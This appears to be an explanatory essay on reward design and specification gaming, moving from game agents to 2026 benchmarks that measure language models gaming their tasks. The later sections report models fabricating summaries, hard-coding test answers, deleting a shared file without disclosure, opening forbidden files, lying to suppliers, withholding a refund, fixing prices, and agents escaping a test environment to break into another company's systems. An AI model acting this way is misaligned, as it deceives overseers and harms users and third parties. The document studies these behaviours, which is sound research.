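*COA-GPT* had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, write battle plans for the scenario. Plans based on text alone scored higher on average than all the trained agents, but lost more friendly units and destroyed about as many enemies. The extra points probably came from crossings, unless the two papers counted crossings differently. The paper says losses were heavier because each unit received a single order at the start and could not adapt. It also concludes that the plans fit the commander's intent better than those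 of other AI methods, but whether they do depends on how much the commander minds losing units. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most, and so did best on those two counts regardless of how much a lost unit is worth relative to a destroyed one.

### Rewarding the pieces or the result

A designer can avoid deciding how many points each loss should take away by rewarding only the result, and chess shows why this is attractive. Players traditionally count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. Suppose a learning program gains these points for pieces it captures, loses them for pieces it gives up, and gets 1 point for winning the game. Giving up the queen to force checkmate then scores −9 + 1 = −8, while winning a pawn and drawing scores 1. Raising the reward for winning to 100 fixes this case, but the program would still not give up its queen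 to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, since that adds only 5 points on average.

Dharna and colleagues mention chess as a task in which the agent can simply receive +1 for a win. With no other reward, a piece is worth whatever it adds to the chance of winning from the current position, so a rook that is vital in one position may be useless in another. The program has to work out these values itself. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess only from the results of games against itself, became known for sacrificing pawns and pieces for advantages that took many moves to appear. Older programs that counted material could also sacrifice pieces, because they ranked checkmate above any amount of material, but they did so most reliably when their search extended far enough ahead to reach the payoff.

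An agent rewarded only for winning would sacrifice all but one of its units if that improved its chances even slightly. The designer wants this in chess, where pieces have no value apart from the result, but not when the units stand for people.

Rewarding only the result also makes learning harder. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the stated goal is to win as many battles as possible. According to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of them. The usual reward, set out in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), therefore gives points for damage to the enemy, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and deducts nothing for friendly losses.

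The agents in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless learned to pull back injured units, since a surviving unit can keep doing damage. They also learned to sacrifice a unit to deceive the opponent. Both tactics make sense when a unit's only value is what it can still contribute to the battle.

### Raising the price of friendly losses

*UneVEn* (2020) tested what happens when friendly losses do count, noting that a cautious general might want a higher penalty for losing units. Its reward function subtracts *p* times as many points for a friendly unit's damage or death as it adds for an enemy's. At *p* = 1, losses on both sides count equally.

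A simplified battle of eight against eight shows what *p* does to a team that is still learning. Count each unit as 1 point and leave out the bonus for winning. Suppose a win costs three units, and a defeat costs all eight but destroys three enemies. Winning then returns 8 − 3p and losing returns 3 − 8p, while a team that keeps out of range gets 0. If the team wins a fraction *q* of its fights, fighting is better when

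q > (8p − 3)/(5 + 5p).

At p = 0, the team should always fight. At p = 0.5, it should fight if it wins more than 13% of the time, and at p = 1, more than 50%. The bonus for winning would lower these thresholds, but a beginner may still do better by staying away.

In the experiments, two standard methods for training teams, VDN and QMIX, won almost every battle on the tested maps at p = 0.5. At p = 1, they and several newer methods failed on many maps, including a battle between two groups of eight marines that is classed as easy in the benchmark. A team that wins this battle has destroyed eight units and kept at least one of its own, so winning scores above zero even at p = 1. The agents did not learn to fight well, even though doing so was still the highest-scoring strategy.

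*UneVEn* traces the failure to how the agents learn to cooperate. Each agent judges an action by its average result given what its teammates currently do, and early in training those teammates act almost at random. The paper isolates this in a hunting game with eight predators and three prey. A catch earns 1 point and needs at least three predators to choose "capture" at once. If only one or two try, the team receives a small penalty. With six actions available, two partners acting at random both choose "capture" about once in 36 times, so nearly every early attempt fails. VDN learned the game with a penalty of 0.004 but not with 0.008, which is still less than a hundredth of the reward for a catch.

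The paper's own method trains a team on several versions of the game at once, with slightly different rewards, and uses the versions the team can already play to guide exploration. Teams trained this way learned the hunting game at every penalty tested, up to 0.016, and did better than teams trained with the other methods on all the *StarCraft* maps at p = 1.

*QTRAN++* (2020) reports that when agents trained with QMIX were penalized for damage to friendly units, they ran away from the enemy without fighting in the hardest battles. But in some other battles the penalty made learning faster. The paper suggests that it gives the agents more frequent feedback.

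*UneVEn* points to another possible reason. The benchmark's original reward ignores the sign of changes in enemy health, so agents can earn points when an enemy's shields recover. The version with a penalty corrects this fault. On some maps, the correction improved results even when friendly losses had no weight, so some of the faster learning in *QTRAN++* may have had little to do with the penalty itself. Both papers measured success by battles won, not units saved, so they show the drawbacks of a penalty more clearly than its benefits.

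### Who pays for a sacrifice

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, had a much longer list of prices. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the full list, which includes these entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
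| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| A hero's death | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |

Judging by these entries alone, losing the courier takes 10 points from the team, as much as ten hero deaths. The 0.6-point penalty for killing an enemy hero is also misleading by itself. The designers added it to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience that earn points. One event can trigger several entries, so a designer has to add them up to find its total effect on the score.

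Since each hero receives its own reward, a sacrifice that helps the team may still be a bad deal for the hero who dies. The designers controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ (tau). If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)·ρ + τ·ρ̄.

Suppose a hero dies so that a teammate can collect 300 gold, worth 1.8 points. Ignoring the health that the dying hero loses and whatever the enemy gains, the dying hero receives −1 at τ = 0. At τ = 1, every hero receives the team average, (1.8 − 1)/5 = 0.16. The dying hero's reward becomes positive when τ exceeds about 0.86. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, but they used lower values early in training because individual rewards made it clearer which hero had played well.

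They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more near the end, so without this correction the agents would have learned mainly from the late stages. The correction also reduces the points lost through late sacrifices. Before the program subtracts the enemy's average reward, a win is worth as much as 25 hero deaths at the start of the game and about 116 after half an hour.

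In a smaller experiment, the designers removed the whole list and rewarded the agent only for the final result. The agent reached 155 on a skill scale where a random player has 0 and a gap of 8.3 means winning about 80% of games, compared with 100 for a hand-written program. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full list. It seemed weaker at the start of games but coordinated its fights well towards the end. The designers had also extended its planning horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the reward was not the only difference. Still, the experiment suggests that a result-only reward can work even in a long and complicated game with enough extra training.

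### Paying for rescues

A bonus for each rescue has a problem that a penalty for each loss does not, because the agent can earn the bonus only when someone is in danger. Suppose Vault no longer ends when the player frees the hostage. Reaching the hostage takes ten moves, and a kidnapper recaptures the hostage ten moves after each rescue unless the player first spends five moves locking the kidnapper up. The table compares three rewards over 200 moves, without discounting.

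| Behaviour | 5 points per rescue | 5 points if the hostage is free at the end | −0.1 per move in captivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free the hostage, then lock up the kidnapper | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Free the hostage every time, never lock up the kidnapper | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Wait, then free the hostage on the last move | 5 | 5 | −20 |

With a bonus per rescue, leaving the kidnapper at large gives ten times the return of stopping him. A reward for safety at the end removes that incentive, but it gives the same return whether the player rescues the hostage early or waits until the last move. Of the three schemes, only the penalty for every move in captivity favours a quick and permanent rescue. But if the player could kill the hostage on the first move, the captivity would end there and the return would be −0.1, so the designer also has to set a penalty for the hostage's death.

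Another remedy is to deduct 5 points whenever the kidnapper takes the hostage back. Ten rescues and ten recaptures then add up to zero. TigerClaw scores the riverbed this way, deducting as many points for retreating as it awards for crossing.

This example is a thought experiment. The Bulbasaur agents in *Pokémon Red* weren't rescuing anyone either, but the healing loop they found shows that an agent rewarded for repairing damage may learn to make sure more damage occurs.

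### Destruction that costs nothing

An agent has no reason to make even one extra move to protect something its score leaves out. Leike and colleagues built a small game to show this. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move. A box stands in the way. The shorter route pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from, while a slightly longer route leaves it where it can still be moved back. The designers want the agent to take the longer route, and a hidden performance measure deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one stuck in a corner. Both learning algorithms they tested earned high rewards and ignored what happened to the box.

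The designers could have put the hidden penalty into the reward, but then they would need to foresee every vase, wall and box that an agent might damage. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. One proposal compares the current state *s* with the state *s₀* that would have come about if the agent had done nothing, and gives the agent

R − λ·d(s, s₀),

where *d* measures the difference between the two states and λ sets a price for all changes at once.

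Leike and colleagues point out that penalising an agent for differences from what would have happened without it works badly when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. If a hostage would otherwise die, the hostage's survival counts as a side effect. With 5 points for the rescue and a penalty of 6 for the change, the agent leaves the hostage to die. If the program measures the difference only at the end, the agent can free the hostage, collect 5 points and then put the hostage back in danger to avoid the penalty. Comparing with the starting state instead, or penalising only changes that the agent can't undo, avoids treating the rescue as damage as long as the hostage is alive at the start.

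These methods also discourage losses the designer wants the agent to accept. A captured chess piece doesn't return to the board, and a unit lost in TigerClaw stays lost, so a penalty on irreversible changes applies to a brilliant sacrifice as well as to a broken vase. Leike and colleagues want agents to avoid effects unrelated to their main objective, which would exempt the sacrifice, but a measure of distance between states does not identify which effects are related. The designer can lower λ until worthwhile sacrifices raise the agent's total score, but this also reduces the penalty for careless damage. Exempting certain objects instead requires another list.

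Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why such instructions are hard to turn into points. "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, while an ordinary reward depends on what it does. They proved that for any single, fully known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the instruction requires, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the instruction is trivial. In the box game, the designer would have to work out all the positions where the box gets stuck for each new level.

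### Can one sum of rewards express every aim?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The rule "Never trade a hostage for points" is a useful test of this hypothesis, because many people would want a rescue robot to follow it and it seems to allow no exchange rate between hostages and points.

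Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one desired policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that the hypothesis holds, because the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This also works for the hostage rule, but only if the designer already knows the right action in every situation.

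A goal might instead be a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than the rest. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for some of these sets, no reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can achieve this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result. For example, suppose a player passes two switches and should leave exactly one on. Let the rewards be a₁ for on and a₀ for off at the first switch, and b₁ and b₀ at the second. The two good policies earn a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁, and the two bad ones earn a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀. The good policies together earn the same total as the bad ones, so they cannot both score higher than both bad ones. The problem disappears if the state at the second switch includes a record of the first choice.

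Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, begin with preferences between outcomes, including outcomes that depend on chance. They proved that a single reward can represent such preferences exactly when they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
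- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event before two outcomes multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that event.

When the conditions hold, the value of an event followed by a history *h* is the event's reward plus the value of *h* multiplied by the event's discount factor. This paper, which Abel also co-wrote, explains both kinds of counterexample from 2021. The switches break the last condition. The other kind depends on what an agent would do in situations it never reaches, so it involves no difference in outcomes.

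The hostage rule violates continuity. Suppose one option keeps the hostage alive and earns no points, and the other is a gamble that ends with either a living hostage and 100 points or a dead hostage. Continuity requires some risk of death at which the two options are equally good. Under the rule, the gamble is better at zero risk and worse at any risk above zero, so no such risk exists.

In any one finite game, a large enough penalty makes the best-scoring policy follow the rule, but no single penalty is large enough for every game. If a game offers at most 100 points apart from the hostage and every action has a certain result, a penalty of 101 for the hostage's death is enough. If the player can earn all 100 points by accepting an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the penalty has to exceed 100,000, and for a one-in-a-million risk, 100 million.

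Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly, as well as the best one, because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy. They proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't express strict priority of one reward over another, except in trivial cases. It also can't express the goal of maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another.

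A limit on risk can also violate independence. Suppose the designer wants as many points as possible with at most a 10% chance that the hostage dies. The designer prefers a plan that earns 10 points with no risk to one that earns 100 points with a 16% risk, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out the plan or does nothing, which is safe and earns no points. The risky plan then has an 8% risk, which is within the limit, and earns 50 points on average, while the safe plan earns 5, so the designer now prefers the risky plan.

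*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. If the other conditions hold and continuity applies among safe outcomes, the agent needs a two-part reward instead of a single number. The agent compares plans by safety first and uses points only to break ties. In the hostage example, it chooses the plan with the lowest risk of death, even if another plan earns more points.

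Taken literally, this rule is extreme. Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the points would hardly ever matter, and a robot would give up everything else to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk. Most people who say "never" probably accept tiny risks to a hostage for other benefits. If so, their preferences may satisfy continuity, and they have an exchange rate that they would rather not state. This seems the best defence of the single number in the hostage case, though the designer would still have to find that rate.

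A score that deducts 10 points per unit also treats the certain loss of three units the same as a 30% chance of losing ten, though a commander who needs a reserve might much prefer the certain loss. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward can build the usual forms of risk aversion into the return across all possible histories when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information about past rewards to the state can fix one of their examples. For the commander, this would mean a reward that depends on how many units the force has already lost.

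Later papers mostly accept the theorem and argue about how much it covers. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not designed to capture, though it does not contest the hypothesis on its own terms. Abel and Ho treat reward as a language for describing preferences, in which a number such as 7 means nothing by itself. They add that researchers have valued ordinary rewards largely for being easy to compute with, whatever their limits as a language.

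*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward can encode only goals whose parts the designer can compare. Suppose there are two hostages and time to save only one. A designer may refuse to rank them, but in a sum of points one rescue must score higher than the other or both must score exactly the same. If they score the same, the points from a single coin on the way to one hostage are enough to make the agent save that one.

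## Does a more capable agent serve the intention better?

In SisterSaviour, a better planner rescues the hostages when killing one earns 2 points, and kills them when killing one earns 6. This suggests that more capability generally solves the problem of deceptive rewards and worsens that of misspecified ones. The claim about deceptive rewards is nearly true by definition, because they mislead only agents that search too little or in the wrong places. But the effect also depends on which capability the agent gains. The combined planner that explored more won SisterSaviour far more often, but lost most of its games of *Plaqueattack*.

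It is uncertain whether a more capable agent serves the designer's intention better. It finds more loopholes, but it may also be able to do the job without them, and if it can read, it may know what the designer meant.

### Larger networks, lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a busy highway, setting Covid restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each task they defined a true reward, trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from it, and measured how the agents scored on both.

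The paper sorts its nine proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the area or period that matters, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion into local streets.

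| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
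| Covid | Penalty for illness too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Covid | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting in place of the score | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the agents became more capable. These five included only one of the four misweighted proxies but three of the four ontological ones. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if getting the proportions wrong did less harm than measuring the wrong thing.

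The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The clearest result came from a highway where cars join from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

Some invented numbers show how stopping on the ramp can raise the average speed but lengthen the average journey. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other twenty drive at 30, and the average speed across all 21 rises to 28.6. Over three kilometres, each of the twenty saves 20 seconds. But if the car on the ramp takes an hour to get through, the average journey grows from two minutes to almost four and a half.

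Pan and colleagues call such a jump in behaviour a phase transition. They warn that a designer who extrapolates from smaller agents may fail to predict it.

They also tried other kinds of capability. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More Covid testing, which gives the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In *Riverraid*, agents trained with too little weight on smooth movement improved on both rewards at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The table lists no fall for this proxy, apparently because it reports the effect of network size.

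The other *Riverraid* proxy is a good counterexample to the general rule. The game awards points for destroying enemies, but the researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, steered better and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. The score went up although the proxy discouraged the most obvious way of scoring. (Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start while the game clock runs, which is an excellent way not to shoot anyone.)

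The insulin result depends on whose intention counts. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the prices the researchers used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units cancel the saving from one avoided visit. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so it did worse by the true reward, which was cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator but made the patient's health the true reward and used a proxy that puts saving money on insulin first. An agent that counts as a failure in the first study might therefore count as a success in the second.

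### When to stop optimising

The rise and fall of the *Riverraid* agent's true reward is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how often this happens and why.

The researchers generated many small artificial problems, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards and with proxies that ranged from near copies to unrelated rewards. They then calculated what an agent would do under increasing optimisation pressure, from random behaviour to the policy that maximises the proxy. In 19.3% of their 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. This is not an estimate of how often real designers will see such a fall, since nobody designed these proxies and even a tiny fall counted. But because the researchers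 calculated the policies exactly, the falls come from the proxy alone and not from poor search.

The explanation is geometric. Suppose a cleaning robot has twelve minutes to divide between a kitchen and a bedroom. The proxy reward is 2 points per minute in the kitchen and 1 in the bedroom, while the owner's true reward is the reverse. The robot starts idle and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

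| Stage | Kitchen minutes | Bedroom minutes | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Proxy maximised | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

While the robot has idle minutes, working more in both rooms raises both the proxy return and the owner's return. Once it has no idle minutes left, it can earn more proxy reward only by taking minutes from the bedroom, and each minute it moves leaves the owner worse off. In larger problems the robot may reach many such limits. Each one changes how it can keep raising its proxy reward, and any of these changes could hurt the owner.

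Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. Treat each reward as an arrow whose components are its weights, here (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let θ be the angle between the arrows. The agent should stop before the next stage if

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy arrow,

where the distance measures how much the agent's behaviour changes. In the example, θ is about 37°, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The first stage gains 2.24 points per unit of distance and the second only 0.71. The robot therefore stops at eight minutes and four, where the true return is highest along this path. It never finds the owner's favourite plan, twelve minutes in the bedroom, because the proxy does not lead there.

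The rule works only if the designer knows an upper limit for θ. If the designer of this robot wrongly believed that θ was below about 18°, the rule would let the robot continue to the last row and would not protect the owner at all. Caution also has a downside, because if the proxy had been correct all along, stopping would have lost the owner 4 points out of 24. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Falls were also less severe for short-sighted agents, which fits the results with MONA.

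### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer might choose average speed as a proxy because, among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their tasks, even where the agents exploited the difference between them.

This is why Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a correlation under a reference policy, which they call the base policy. Here the base policy could be ordinary human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop forever on a ramp, so the correlation doesn't measure what happens when a car does.

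They proved a limit on how badly things can go. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned, and let r be the correlation. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how differently the new policy spends its time from the base policy. It is the new policy's share of time in a situation divided by the base policy's share, averaged over situations in proportion to the new policy's time in each, minus 1.

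Suppose r is 0.8, and the new policy spends 80% of its time in situations that take up half of the base policy's time. Then χ² is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.36, and the formula subtracts 0.36. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.175. But if the new policy spends half its time on something the base policy does once in 10,000 steps, χ² is about 2,500 and the formula subtracts 30. The proxy would have to improve by more than 30 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If the base policy never does it, the theorem does not apply.

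This suggests subtracting a penalty for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The table shows the median true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy plus penalty for straying | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
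| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty turned a disastrous result into an improvement in all three tasks, though in the Covid task the agent still missed most of the possible improvement. The reported results somewhat overstate the method's benefit because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward would not need the proxy. The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to discover good strategies that nobody uses yet.

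On this account, the danger depends on how far an agent's behaviour departs from what the designer intended. A more capable agent can depart further, but it doesn't have to.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 count as gaming

For language models, the evidence used to be mostly anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 of them from across machine learning, but people remember anecdotes because they are surprising, so a collection can't show how often such behavior occurs. Several groups published rates in 2026.

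*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight test settings. In one, a customer-service model must give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones. In another, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The model games the task if it makes up a summary for that file that passes the automatic check.

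In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in realistic ways.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a clue that leads to a way of cheating. For example, a model has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and the image file refers to another file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but opening the second file counts as cheating.

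The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. Its reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model had to free up space in shared file storage. The model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

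| Test | What counts as gaming | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An unintended action that scores highly | Highest for Grok 4, lowest for two Claude models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pass rate on visible tests minus pass rate on hidden tests | From no gap to 100 percentage points in single runs |
| Phan and colleagues | Trying to get help that the task's framing rules out, even without success | 11.2% to 77.9% |
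| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

These definitions differ so much that the percentages are not comparable. The gap in *SpecBench* is the furthest from what most people would call cheating. Its agents rarely exploited the tests. Far more often, they built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. In one of the rare exploits, an agent asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

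*CheatBench* has a different weakness, which is that honest work cannot succeed in several of its tasks. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted one, and the grader for creative writing marks a story as below standard unless it nearly copies another candidate's. The models don't know this, so opening the forbidden file is still cheating. But the cheating rates measure what models do after honest attempts keep failing, and they are probably higher than in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues also point out that a low score shows only that a model did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

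### Capability or training?

The best evidence on causes comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the first. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training included many programming problems. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

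Even here, the effects of capability and training are hard to separate. Some of the first models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to look for exploits, or it may have made them competent enough to use one.

Letting the same model think for longer changes its capability without new training. All six models tested this way gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. The effect of extra thinking therefore seems weak.

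In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so a well-built program and a hollow one could earn about the same score. The boat race on a grid had the same fault, since driving laps and stepping back and forth earned equal points. When good and bad solutions score the same, an agent that finds the good one easy is more likely to produce it, so capability helps the designer even though the score is misspecified.

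But greater capability did not remove the problem. The gap grew with the size of the task, and among the worst tenth of runs it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. More searching did not reliably close it. The agent with the lookup table had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded the compiler because the table scored higher.

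In *CheatBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less on matched tasks than newer models from the same companies. They were less able to find the clues, but they also acted on fewer of the clues they did find, so capability may not fully explain the difference. GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks.

Among newer models, the trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5 cheated in about 49% of cases and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in about 11%, excluding one category that measures flattery. Gray Swan's results show the same pattern. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. These are among the strongest models available, and the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and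 Anthropic models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The most likely explanation is that some developers have started training against this behaviour, or have stopped accidentally rewarding it. The benchmarks can't confirm this, because outsiders don't know how the companies trained these models. The results do show that cheating doesn't simply rise with capability. The same model's cheating rate can also change with the tools it uses. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with general-purpose tools instead of Meta's own, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

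A lower rate of cheating does not always mean less harm. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five broke the rules at some point. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. InternetUA reports that in the same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

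### Agents that play for points or money

In the benchmarks described so far, the agent mostly cheats a grader. In other tests it earns points in ways that harm the characters around it, as the player in SisterSaviour does.

Pan later co-wrote *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), which introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player chooses what happens next and earns points for achievements. Labels on the scenes record when a choice hurts someone, breaks a moral rule or gains power over others. Agents trained to maximise points tended to do more of these things. But the researchers could steer language-model agents towards less harmful choices, and some agents both scored higher and behaved better than others. The models they used are now very old.

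Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include the same conflict in one of their settings, an office task. A model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota by recording a colleague's sale as its own, or by recording a sale with too large a discount. This was among the settings that models gamed most often.

In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a language model also has to invest. It runs a simulated vending machine, so it must spend money on stock, wait for deliveries and sell at a profit. In the first version, from 2025, every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In those runs the models didn't find good play, much like the agents in Invest.

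Later models invested much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. It also promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and money kept this way counts toward the balance just as sales income does. It lied to suppliers to get better prices and, in a version with several machines, agreed on prices with its competitors.

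This seems to fit the general rule that greater capability fixes the first failure and exposes the second. But the model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Taking that literally counts as following instructions, while considering what a business owner would normally want means guessing at limits that nobody stated. Stronger models have come out since, and the cheating benchmarks suggest that they may not behave the same way.

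### Knowing the intention and gaming the score anyway

The agents in Flower and CoinRun had no information about what their designers wanted except the reward. Language models usually have much more, which is an objection to treating their failures as the same thing. A boat that circles in a lagoon has no way to tell that it is supposed to race, but a model that opens a forbidden file may have enough information to recognize that it shouldn't.

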